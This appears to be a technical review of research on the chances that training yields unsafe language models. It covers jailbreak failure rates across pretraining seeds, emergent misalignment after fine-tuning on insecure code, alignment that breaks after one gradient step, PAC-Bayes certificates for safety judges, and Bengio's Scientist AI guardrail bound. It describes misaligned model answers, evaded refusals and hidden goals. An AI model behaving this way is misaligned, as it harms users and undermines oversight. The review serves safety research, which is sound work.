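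Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay instead classified unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only where fitting the data required it.

They also found a way to predict how individual networks would behave. If a network's attention, measured only on familiar strings, tracked whether brackets closed before they opened, the network usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. This worked even though some of the attention heads involved hindered the rule rather than carrying it out. The predictions required examining each trained network, and knowing the distribution over weights does not replace that examination.

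### Pretraining seeds in language models

The best evidence for larger language models concerns which requests they refuse. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started from models with a billion weights, pretrained on 25 different data mixtures with three seeds each. They gave every model the same safety training with two further seeds, which made 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 prompts designed to get round its safety training, and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

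| What two models shared | Correlation between their failure rates, prompt by prompt |
|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

These correlations are corrected for the error from having only 20 responses. The agreement is partly due to some prompts working on almost any model. Even so, a correlation of about 0.8 means much of the pattern is predictable without knowing the pretraining run. The prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7 per cent less often on a model from another run on the same data. The data accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in the overall failure rate, and the pretraining run accounted for 32 per cent.

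Training runs with the same random seed can also produce models that behave differently. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same starting weights and data order but on different hardware. The new models agreed with the original, and with each other, barely more than runs with different seeds did. Processors can add numbers in slightly different orders, and training apparently amplified the tiny differences that result. This complicates Scherlis and Belrose's suggestion of measuring the set of initial weights that lead to a behaviour, because the same initial weights may lead to different behaviours.

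Other measurements vary less. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten pretraining seeds at each of five model sizes on standard tasks, internal representations and the course of training, and finds language modelling largely stable. These results are compatible with those of Chang and colleagues, since models with similar average performance can still differ on particular prompts.

### Emergent misalignment

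Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated inputs. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers (ones that conflict with its developers' intentions) to many questions unrelated to code. Later work produced the same effect with bad advice on other topics. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent, respectively, of prompts outside those topics.

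At least two solutions fit the fine-tuning data. A model could give bad advice only on the topic it was trained on, or it could become worse in general. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite experiments by Soligo and others in which the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for narrower solutions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate to push the model into a different minimum. No schedule gave a clearly better-behaved model at the same or lower training loss, and misalignment mostly rose as the training loss fell. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to find, but they acknowledge that all their runs may have ended in the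 same minimum, in which case the schedules did not test any alternative.

Researchers can forecast where the misalignment will be worst. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the model's internal representations before fine-tuning to measure each test prompt's distance from the average fine-tuning prompt. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73, so closer prompts tended to produce more harmful answers. The correlation was close to zero for the answers the model gave before fine-tuning.

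This number overstates how precise the forecast is for single prompts, because the reported figures use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the network layer with the best correlation. Distance also ranks the prompts without indicating whether misalignment will appear at all. That depends on details such as format. Rewriting the same fine-tuning content from advice into code, or from code into advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5 per cent.

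A measure based on volume might have forecast emergent misalignment if it could have been estimated reliably. If the narrow and general solutions have equal loss, singular learning theory puts the posterior odds between them at roughly n^Δλ, where n is the number of fine-tuning examples and Δλ is the difference between the two solutions' local learning coefficients. With 6,000 examples and a difference of 2, the odds would be 36 million to 1. An estimate of Δλ with the wrong sign would favour the wrong solution just as strongly, and Ji and colleagues found that standard sampling around a billion-weight model was unreliable.

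The general solution is reportedly stable, which is encouraging for this approach because it suggests a large volume. But comparing volumes requires having both solutions, as Wang and Murfet did in their bracket experiment, so someone has to think of them first. Li and colleagues note that Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident.

Fine-tuning usually ends before the weights become independent of their starting point, so it could also favour a solution with less volume if that solution is closer to the starting point. A volume measure might therefore have ranked the general solution above the narrow one if someone had compared them, but it would not have shown that a general solution existed.

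### A target distribution over outputs

In reinforcement learning from a reward, developers often specify a target distribution over the model's outputs directly. They reward good outputs but add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. For a prompt x, let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives output y, π(y | x) the probability under the new model, and R(x, y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

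average of R − β KL(π, π₀)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model's outputs from those of the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum by holding the prompt fixed. The output probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a constant c to the condition for a maximum:

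R − β(log(π/π₀) + 1) + c = 0

Solving for π gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β)

This has the form of a Gibbs distribution, with reward in place of negative loss and β in place of temperature. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 1 per cent of the time, and the reward for that answer is 2 lower than for any other. With β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e⁻⁴, reducing its probability to about 0.02 per cent. With β = 0.1, the probability falls to about 2 in 100 billion. It never reaches zero. If the reward wrongly favoured the harmful answer, the same formula would make that answer more common.

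The prediction is more direct than one about weights because it describes the model's outputs. But the derivation applies to one prompt at a time, and the training objective includes only training prompts. For any other prompt, the objective contains no reward and usually no penalty, so any response is consistent with the optimum.

A neural network uses the same weights for many prompts, so training on some of them changes its answers to others. If it instead stored its answers in a table with a separate row for each prompt, training would leave the untrained rows as they were in the reference model. Suppose a network's log-odds of refusing are w₁ on a trained prompt and w₁ + w₂ on an untrained one. The optimum fixes w₁ but not w₂, just as the digit images don't constrain the weights for their black corners. The network's behaviour on the untrained prompt then depends on the starting weights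 and the optimiser.

### Alike today, different after an update

Two models can compute the same function and still respond differently to further training. The model from the second section, which multiplies its input by two weights, u and w, computes the same function at u = w = 1 as at u = 10 and w = 0.1. A small gradient step changes the product uw in proportion to u² + w², which is 2 for the balanced weights and about 100 for the unbalanced ones. A step on the same new example therefore changes the unbalanced model's output about 50 times as much.

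A distribution over weights includes this difference, which a distribution over functions leaves out. In this simple model, SGD drifts towards balanced weights, so it would tend to produce the less sensitive version. No such result covers the safety behaviour of a large language model.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, a model that never gives a forbidden output may begin to do so after a single gradient step, even on harmless data. No test of the model's current inputs and outputs can rule this out, because a robust model and a fragile one may give identical answers until the update.

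They also produced language models with this weakness. A fragile version of Llama 3.2 3B gave safe responses to 95.4 per cent of the harmful requests in one benchmark. After one training step on 32 ordinary instructions, that fell to 8.5 per cent, while the original model stayed at about 97 per cent throughout. The effect depended on the new data. After a step on mathematics problems, the fragile model still gave safe responses to 92.3 per cent of the requests.

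Bakman and colleagues made these models fragile on purpose, and they do not know whether ordinary training ever produces such fragility. They think milder forms of it may arise naturally, in which a model's behaviour deteriorates only after many harmless updates or a few malicious ones.

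## What does a guarantee averaged over weights promise about one deployed model?

A guarantee averaged over weights limits how often a randomly drawn model makes mistakes on inputs like its training data. On its own, it gives very little information about how one deployed model handles rare or unfamiliar inputs. The usual guarantees of this kind are PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). They hold for any training method, even if the optimiser has not reached a stationary distribution.

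Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts from a simple version. Let r(w) be the fraction of the n training examples that a network with weights w gets wrong, and R(w) its error rate on new examples from the same source. Before looking at the data, choose a prior P over weights and a positive number T. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q over weights satisfies

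R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + T[KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ)] + 1/(8nT)

R(Q) and r(Q) are the averages of R(w) and r(w) over weights drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior P, measured in nats, and it is large when Q concentrates on weights that are improbable under the prior. The number δ is the chance of drawing a training set so unrepresentative that the bound fails. The training examples must be independent draws from one distribution. Because the bound covers every Q at once, we can choose Q after seeing the data.

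Suppose the divergence is 5,000 nats, there are a million examples, and we want 95 per cent confidence, so log(1/δ) is about 3. With T = 0.000005, the middle term is 0.000005 × 5,003, or about 0.025, and the last term is also 0.025. The average error on new examples is at most about 5 percentage points above the average training error. If the training error is zero, a tighter bound by Maurer, which Alquier also describes, limits the error on new examples to about 0.5 per cent.

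If Q is the prior P restricted to a region of weights, the divergence KL(Q‖P) is minus the logarithm of that region's volume, measured as its probability under P. For the 31-million-weight language model whose volume Scherlis and Belrose estimated, this is about 830 million nats. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 percentage points would then take about 166 billion independent examples.

### Why the Gibbs distribution gives the best bound

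Only two terms of the bound depend on Q: the training error r(Q) and the penalty T·KL(Q‖P). To find the Q that makes their sum smallest, write the Gibbs distribution with the prior as a separate factor:

G(w) = P(w) exp(−r(w)/T) / Z

where Z makes the total probability 1. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

r(Q) + T·KL(Q‖P) = T·KL(Q‖G) − T log Z

The last term does not depend on Q. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is Q = G. This is the free energy argument from the first section, with divergence from the prior in place of entropy. Langevin dynamics run to equilibrium on this loss would sample from the distribution with the best bound of this form.

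Real training differs from this ideal in two ways. The error rate has no useful gradient, so networks train on cross-entropy, which lacks the upper limit this bound requires. The best temperature may also differ from the ordinary Bayesian posterior's, which is 1/n. In the example, the best temperature is five times as high. At 1/n, the bound's last term alone would be 12.5 percentage points.

### From an average to a single model

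A developer who releases a single model needs a bound on that model's error. An average error of 5 per cent across networks could mean that every network gets 5 per cent of inputs wrong, or that one network in 20 gets all of them wrong and the rest get none wrong. By Markov's inequality, up to one network in k may have an error rate at least k times the average.

Alquier gives a bound for a single draw of the weights. It replaces the averages with R(w) and r(w) for the drawn weights, and the divergence with log(Q(w)/P(w)). The probability 1 − δ covers the draw of the weights as well as the training data. Higher confidence loosens the bound very little. In the example above, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a billion adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the bound.

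The difficulty is that somebody has to know Q(w)/P(w) at the released weights. For the Gibbs distribution this ratio is exp(−r(w)/T)/Z, and after substitution r(w) cancels:

R(w) ≤ T log(1/Z) + T log(1/δ) + 1/(8nT)

The same limit applies to every draw, but calculating it requires Z, the prior average of exp(−r(w)/T). Weights with low error can dominate this average even when they are so rare that random sampling would miss them. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) notes that a similar bound by Catoni is impossible to compute in its original form because of an average over the prior.

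For SGD, nobody knows Q(w) either. One substitute is a Gaussian around the trained weights, which can be wide if the minimum is flat. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, derives a bound of this kind and finds that, if the prior is equally wide in every direction, the bound is vacuous for large networks unless the curvature spectrum is nearly flat. A vacuous bound is no better than one we could state without any data, such as an error rate of at most 100 per cent.

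Compression is more practical. If a model can be reconstructed from a code of b bits, a prior that favours short codes can give that model a probability of roughly 2^(−b). The penalty is then about b log 2 nats, and Q puts all its probability on that one model, so the bound involves no averaging over weights. A penalty of 5,000 nats allows a code of about 900 bytes. The weights of a large language model take up gigabytes, so a useful bound needs either an enormous data set or a code that describes only a small change to an existing model.

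### What current bounds certify for language models

Alquier credits Dziugaite and Roy (2017) with the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. Their upper bounds on error were 16 to 22 per cent for classifiers of handwritten digits whose actual error was about 3 per cent. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, extended such bounds to pretrained language models through extreme compression, but the model with the best bound wrote ungrammatical text.

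Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, needed much less compression because they counted tokens instead of documents as data points. Compressed to about two bits per weight, the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA2 has a certified error of at most 47.5 per cent when predicting the next token, and the 70-billion-weight version at most 58.3 per cent. Random guessing would be wrong 99.99 per cent of the time. The larger model gets the weaker guarantee because its compressed form is longer. Both guarantees cover only contexts that already occur in the data, with a newly drawn next token, so they don't apply to new prompts.

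Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) bound the loss in the same setting in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. For typical values, they calculate a gap of about 1.8 nats per token on top of a training loss of about 2, which gives a certified loss of about 3.8. The typical probability the model gives the correct token is 14 per cent at a loss of 2 nats, but only 2 per cent at 3.8. Finzi and colleagues point out that the quality of a model's generated text may matter more than this loss.

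Bounds on fine-tuned models are closer to what users care about. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first train a teacher by reinforcement learning, without limiting how much its weights change. They then train a student to imitate the teacher, using only a tiny, coarsely rounded change to the original model. Only the student's change counts towards the bound's penalty, and it is on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's. The certified accuracy is 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

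The closest result to a safety guarantee concerns judges, models that classify another model's responses as safe or unsafe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned five judges with up to 8 billion weights. On a benchmark of 300,567 examples, they certified upper bounds of 16.9 to 22.6 per cent on the judges' error rates. Standard LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, gave vacuous bounds because its changes took at least 0.8 million bits to describe. Lamb and colleagues' compact method can need as few as 80 bits, but it raised the test error on this benchmark by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points.

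For an 80-bit change, the penalty on a benchmark of this size is only about 1 percentage point. Nearly all of the certified error would then be the judge's error on its training data, so a tighter theory could hardly improve the certificate. The proof also assumes that the original model does not depend on the certification examples, which is hard to check when that model's training data are secret.

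### Rare inputs

All these bounds average over inputs. Suppose one request in a million is of a certain kind, and a model gives a harmful response to every request of that kind. This adds 0.0001 percentage points to its error rate, so even a bound of 0.5 per cent can't rule out this behaviour. A training set of a million examples has a 37 per cent chance of containing no request of that kind.

A tail-risk bound limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss on the worst fraction α of inputs. If the loss measures severity on a scale, only about αn of the n examples fall in this tail, so the same precision takes roughly 1/α times as much data. For yes-or-no failures with an overall error rate R, the average loss in the tail is R/α, up to a maximum of 1, so the bound is informative only if R is below α. To show that a model fails on at most half of the worst millionth of inputs,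 R must be at most one in two million. With a divergence of 5,000 nats, Maurer's bound would require about 10 billion labelled examples with no errors.

If somebody can say which kind of request is dangerous, testing the model directly on such requests takes far less data. If the model handles about 3,000 of them, chosen at random, without a failure, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind. The test doesn't cover dangerous requests that nobody has thought of.

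### Inputs from a different source

The bounds also assume that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. If no input is more than c times as common in deployment as in training, the error rate can be at most c times as high. A certified error rate of 0.5 per cent becomes 5 per cent at c = 10, which may still be useful. But if users share a way round a model's safety training, a request that made up one input in a million during training could make up one in ten in deployment. Then c is at least 100,000, and the bound is useless because it exceeds 100 per cent. No finite c exists if deployment includes inputs that could never have occurred in training.

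Zhu and colleagues propose a fix that requires labelled examples from the new distribution. Because these examples played no part in choosing the model, the divergence drops out and the gap is at most √(log(1/δ)/2m) for m examples. With 10,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 1.2 percentage points. The calculation is the same as for an ordinary test set and uses neither the prior nor the distribution over weights.

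The new guarantee lasts only until the inputs change again. Lamb and colleagues require a new certificate whenever the developer changes the model the judge monitors, its system prompt or how it samples responses, or when users start sending different prompts. An agent that works with live websites may face a different distribution every day. Zhu and colleagues leave such changing environments to future work.

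### Many queries, many copies

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that making individual failures rare may not be enough, because millions of uses can turn a tiny failure rate into many failures. If each query fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N queries is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent after a million queries and more than 99.99 per cent after ten million. To expect less than one failure in a billion queries, a developer needs p to be below one in a billion. Even for an 80-bit change to a fixed model, a PAC-Bayes certificate for that rate would require nearly 80 billion labelled examples without an error. A fresh test of the finished model would require about 3 billion. Current certificates for safety judges have error rates around 20 per cent,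 far above one in a billion.

Deploying many copies of one model adds a further problem because they share the same weights. Suppose 1 per cent of training runs produce a model with some serious flaw. Among 1,000 independently trained models, we would expect about ten to have it, and more than 25 would be extremely unlikely. If we instead deploy 1,000 copies of one model, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that none has the flaw and a 1 per cent chance that all do.

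Shared flaws also weaken safeguards that use one model to check another. If harm requires both models to have the flaw, and each has a one in 100 chance of having it, the chance that both do is one in 10,000 for independent models but one in 100 for two copies of the same model. Separately trained models probably fall in between, since Chang and colleagues found that even models from different pretraining runs tend to fail on the same prompts.

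## Can one prove that training rarely produces unsafe weights?

Nobody has proved that training rarely produces unsafe weights in a realistic network. Two arguments from 2026 prove it on the condition that certain other quantities are small, but nobody has measured those quantities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in June by a team led by Yoshua Bengio, puts an upper limit on the probability by multiplying how common dangerous models are among untrained networks of equal loss by how much more common training makes them. Oberman, also on Bengio's team, published the other argument in July, which calculates the probability for Langevin dynamics in a single basin.

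A PAC-Bayes bound limits a model's average error, whereas these arguments are meant to limit the chance that training produces a dangerous model at all. In principle, they could therefore cover failures too rare to affect an average.

### A predictor and its guardrail

The June argument is about Scientist AI, a system meant to make honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described it in November 2026 as still under construction. Its central component, the Predictor, is a neural network that estimates the probability of one statement given another and keeps no memory between questions. A separate program, the Scaffold, selects which answers to release and takes any actions.

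The training data distinguish facts from claims. For example, they might include as a fact that the Earth orbits the Sun, but include a flat-earth website's theory only as something the website published. The Predictor then has to estimate whether the theory is true. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to explain what people write without imitating the writers' goals.

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior over statements about the world, given the data, rather than the posterior over weights discussed in earlier sections. The distribution of weights still matters because training may produce a network whose answers differ from the target.

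Developers choose a harmful event H, such as the loss of human control over the system. Before the Scaffold releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of H with and without the release. It withholds the answer if

log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α

where α is a threshold that the developers set. If releasing an answer would double the risk from one in a million to two in a million, the left side is log 2, or about 0.69.

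Small increases can add up. If 10,000 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.001, the total increase could reach 10, which would multiply the odds by about 22,000. A risk of one in a million would become about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second threshold for the whole deployment. A Predictor is dangerous if its guarded answers together raise the log-odds of H above their level with nothing released by more than this threshold.

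The probabilities in this definition come from the ideal posterior, not the real world. If the data are misleading about a hazard, a Predictor can count as safe and still cause harm.

### The short proof

Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into loss bands, each containing all the Predictors whose training loss lies in one narrow interval. Let D be the set of dangerous Predictors, B a loss band, and pₜ the distribution over Predictors after t training steps, so that p₀ describes untrained networks. The proof uses two numbers:

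- R_shell is the largest value of p₀(D | B) in any band, that is, the largest dangerous fraction among untrained networks with similar loss.
- C_bad is a number such that pₜ(D | B) ≤ C_bad p₀(D | B) for every band and every step. It limits how much training can raise the dangerous fraction within a band.

The probability of a dangerous Predictor is the sum over bands of the chance of being in the band times the dangerous fraction there:

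pₜ(D) = Σ pₜ(B) pₜ(D | B) ≤ Σ pₜ(B) C_bad p₀(D | B) ≤ C_bad R_shell

The last step works because the band probabilities add up to 1. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, at most one training run in a million produces a dangerous Predictor. If C_bad is a billion, the bound is 1 and gives no information.

The proof is only a few lines of algebra, so the result depends almost entirely on its premises:

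| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if C_bad is finite |
| The ideal posterior's own guarded answers stay below the threshold for the whole deployment | Assumed |
| Training never rewards a Predictor for what its answers cause | Required of the design |
| R_shell is small for serious harms | Argued |
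| C_bad is small | Argued |

LawZero announced the result in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under stated conditions. It also calls the argument "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The second description is more accurate, because Bengio and colleagues have not estimated either number for any network, and say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

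The theorem also requires that training never reach a set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start. Stochastic collapse, in which SGD draws neurons towards becoming exact copies of one another, could violate this condition.

Bengio and colleagues also offer a simpler result that does not use C_bad, which some readers may doubt is small. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so its guarded answers become as safe as the posterior's. The result holds only in the limit of training. Its assumption also allows large errors on a shrinking fraction of questions, and harm may depend on those questions.

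### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research programme, Bengio argued that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small volume of the space of predictors. The June argument makes a similar claim about dangerous Predictors within each loss band. Serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate risk on many related questions, and few possible patterns of error would do this.

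In one example, the Predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose serious harm to 100 users requires the guardrail to miss 100 critical replies per user, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

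Errors in a neural network are unlikely to be independent, because the same weights produce all the answers. A single defect could cause all 10,000 errors. For example, the guardrail rule compares two estimates of harm, one with the reply sent and one with it withheld. If the network's estimate doesn't depend on whether the reply is sent, the two estimates are equal and every reply passes. If one network in 1,000 has this defect and the chatbot tends to cause harm, the dangerous fraction is about one in 1,000, however many errors the harm requires.

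An untrained network may well have this defect. Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting with estimates near 50 per cent makes dangerously low estimates of harm unlikely. That would help if the guardrail compared each estimate with a fixed limit, but the actual rule uses the difference between two estimates, which is zero when both are 50 per cent. R_shell is the largest dangerous fraction in any band, including bands that contain mostly untrained networks, so it could be close to 1 for this kind of guardrail.

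An appendix to the argument gives a sharper bound for each band, which avoids this problem by weighting bands by how often training visits them. Within a band, it limits the dangerous fraction to

exp(K_train + K_init + log N − dΨ)

Here d is the number of dimensions in which Predictors with the same loss can differ, which is roughly the number of possible questions. Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns become rarer as d grows, and N is the number of such patterns. K_init allows for an uneven starting distribution, and K_train for concentration during training. Bengio and colleagues expect dΨ to be far larger than the other terms.

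They calculate Ψ for an idealised band in which a Predictor's errors point in a random direction. Suppose there are a million dimensions, 100 of which matter for the harm. On average, those 100 contain 0.01 per cent of the squared error. If a Predictor is dangerous only when they contain at least 1 per cent, the formula puts the dangerous fraction below about 10^−7,861. With a threshold of 0.02 per cent, the limit is about 4 in a billion, and with a threshold below the average, the formula gives no useful limit. The threshold probably falls as the total error grows, because a poor Predictor makes large errors everywhere. The rarity argument is therefore weaker early in training.

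Real errors don't point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that Ψ could collapse if the errors that matter for harm lie along flat directions of the loss, where there is the most volume. Errors on rare safety questions could easily lie there, because those questions have little weight in the loss and so add little curvature.

### What consequence-invariance rules out

Informally, training is consequence-invariant if it never rewards, penalises or selects a Predictor because of what its answers cause. Developers can still train the Predictor to forecast those effects. For example, they may penalise a wrong forecast of a bank failure, but they may not prefer one version of the Predictor because its forecasts prevented bank failures. They also may not choose between saved versions based on performance after release.

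The formal definition of consequence invariance uses shuffles, which swap possible futures without changing the past or any prior probabilities. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers stay the same when we apply a shuffle to both the question and the statement whose probability it estimates. Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal posterior has this property, because it depends only on the prior and on past data.

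They illustrate it with a random walk along the whole numbers. In essence, the walker steps right with the probability that the Predictor announces, as long as this is between 1/4 and 3/4, so any announcement in that range is self-fulfilling. A Predictor could use this to steer the walker. Swapping left and right gives an equally probable set of futures, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that announces 70 per cent at position 3 must announce 30 per cent at position −3. It therefore can't steer the walker towards position 5 from both places, because it would have to favour a step to the right at each. It can still steer the walker towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 in place.

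The protection depends on how many shuffles move the harmful event somewhere else, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. Because a partly trained network will almost certainly have lopsided errors, they require the property only of the training process, which must treat a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike.

A symmetric loss may not be enough to achieve that. Gradient steps change weights, and an architecture can make one function easier to reach than its shuffled counterpart even if both have the same loss. Bengio and colleagues describe the formal requirement as strong and hard to test from a system's behaviour.

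### C_bad and the volume hypothesis

Consequence-invariance removes one reason for C_bad to be large, but training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident. Within a band, it may tend to produce networks with small gradients or low curvature, and these may happen to be dangerous more often than others. Bengio and colleagues propose checking whether gradients, curvature or the optimiser's internal state predict some measurable stand-in for danger among networks of equal loss. A strong correlation would be evidence that C_bad is large.

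The bound can be useful even if C_bad is far above 1, provided dangerous Predictors are rare enough at the start. Bengio and colleagues expect K_train to be at most roughly proportional to the number of coordinated errors that the harm requires. If K_train equalled that number in the chatbot example, training could make dangerous Predictors e^10,000, or about 10^4,343, times as common. The final probability would still be negligible if their starting fraction were 10^−20,000. But if it were one in 1,000, an increase by a factor of 1,000 would raise the bound to 1 and make it useless.

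These quantities connect the argument to the volume hypothesis, although Bengio and colleagues do not measure them. For networks with random initial weights, R_shell is a fraction of the volume within a loss band, where volume means probability under the initial distribution. If training selected networks within each band in proportion to that volume, C_bad would be 1. C_bad therefore bounds how much more often training selects dangerous networks than selection by volume would.

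Experiments on the volume hypothesis are therefore relevant, but none measured dangerous behaviour. In Mingard and colleagues' main experiment, SGD produced functions outside the set it shared with the posterior about 58 times as often as Bayesian sampling did. A 58-fold increase would hardly matter if the probability of a dangerous function started at 10^−20,000, but it would matter a great deal if it started at one in 1,000. The experiment also can't show whether some much rarer group of functions became a billion times as common under SGD.

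Measuring R_shell directly faces the same obstacle as guess-and-check, because random initial weights almost never have a loss as low as trained ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest using adversarial search to look for dangerous Predictors and SGLD to explore the bands. They say that finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but a deliberate search can find many examples of something extremely rare. Only a sampler with known probabilities could estimate the fraction of Predictors in a band that are dangerous.

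### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that a capable system trained to predict accurately might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that training would not reward this, because each training run uses a fixed set of data. If an answer changes the world, the effects can appear only in the data for a later run, as ordinary observations.

This reply covers only one run at a time. Developers may redesign the system after seeing how an earlier version performed, and keep the designs whose results they liked. The real-world effects of answers would then influence which Predictor they train next, even if every run followed the rule.

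Another worry is that training could produce a network with a hidden goal that nothing rewards. Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the dangerous answers does not matter. A hidden goal, an ordinary error and a mistaken theory about the world all have to produce the same coordinated pattern to cause H, so D includes all of them. This reply is logically sound, but it depends entirely on the claim that such networks are rare. The next section considers deceptive models that have low training loss.

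A network might also contain information that its answers do not reveal. To limit this, the design includes an Explainer, which generates statements that could explain the data. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and those probabilities affect its final answer. Auditors can read the statements and look for signs of a hidden agent. Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem, because a network may hold information that it can't express in words.

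Some predictions affect whether they come true. Suppose a forecast of a 5 per cent chance that a bank will fail keeps the bank's customers calm, while a forecast of 90 per cent makes them withdraw their money. Either forecast could then be accurate once released, so choosing between them means choosing how likely the bank is to fail. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the Scaffold, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which studies how to handle several self-consistent predictions, also assigns the problem to the Scaffold rather than the Predictor.

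The theorem covers less as the Scaffold does more, a criticism that *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes of Bengio's earlier harm bound and the original Scientist AI proposal. It argues that the guarantee of non-agency applies only to a predictor without scaffolding, and that keeping to this limit is a matter of governance. The June argument goes further by including the guardrail in its definition of danger and requiring audits of the Scaffold's choices. But the theorem cannot ensure that anybody carries out the audits, and it does not cover agents that developers build on top of the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

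### Oberman's bound for the end of training

Oberman replaces the unknown numbers with a model simple enough to solve. Training follows Langevin dynamics on a loss whose curvature in every direction lies between h_min and h_max, both above zero. The failure region F is a set of weights whose loss is at least g above the minimum. At the end of training, the probability of being in F is its stationary probability p∞(F), and Oberman proves a bound of the form

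p∞(F) ≤ K e^(−Ad/2)

where d is the number of weights and K does not depend on d. If A is positive, the bound shrinks exponentially as the network grows.

A short calculation leads to a bound of this kind. Inside F, the factor exp(−loss/T) is at most e^(−g/T), measuring loss from the minimum, so its integral over F is at most V e^(−g/T), where V is the volume of F. Because the curvature never exceeds h_max, the normalising constant is at least (2πT/h_max)^(d/2). Dividing gives

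p∞(F) ≤ V e^(−g/T) (h_max/2πT)^(d/2)

In this form, A = log(2πT/h_max) and K = V e^(−g/T).

The value of A depends on the units of the weights. If we multiply every weight by c, the temperature rises by a factor of c², while the curvature and the ratio g/T stay the same. A therefore rises by 2 log c, which divides the exponential factor by c^d. The volume of the region F grows by a factor of c^d, so the two changes cancel. With 1,000 weights and c = 10, the exponential factor becomes 10^1,000 times smaller and K becomes 10^1,000 times larger. The exponential smallness therefore depends on assuming that the volume of F doesn't grow with d in the chosen units.

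This assumption matters a lot, as the example of a cube shows. If the temperature and all the curvatures are 1, and we leave out the factor e^(−g/T), the bound for a cube with sides of length s is (s/2.51)^d. With 100 weights, the bound is about 10⁻⁴⁰ when s = 1. When s = 3, it is about 60 million, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

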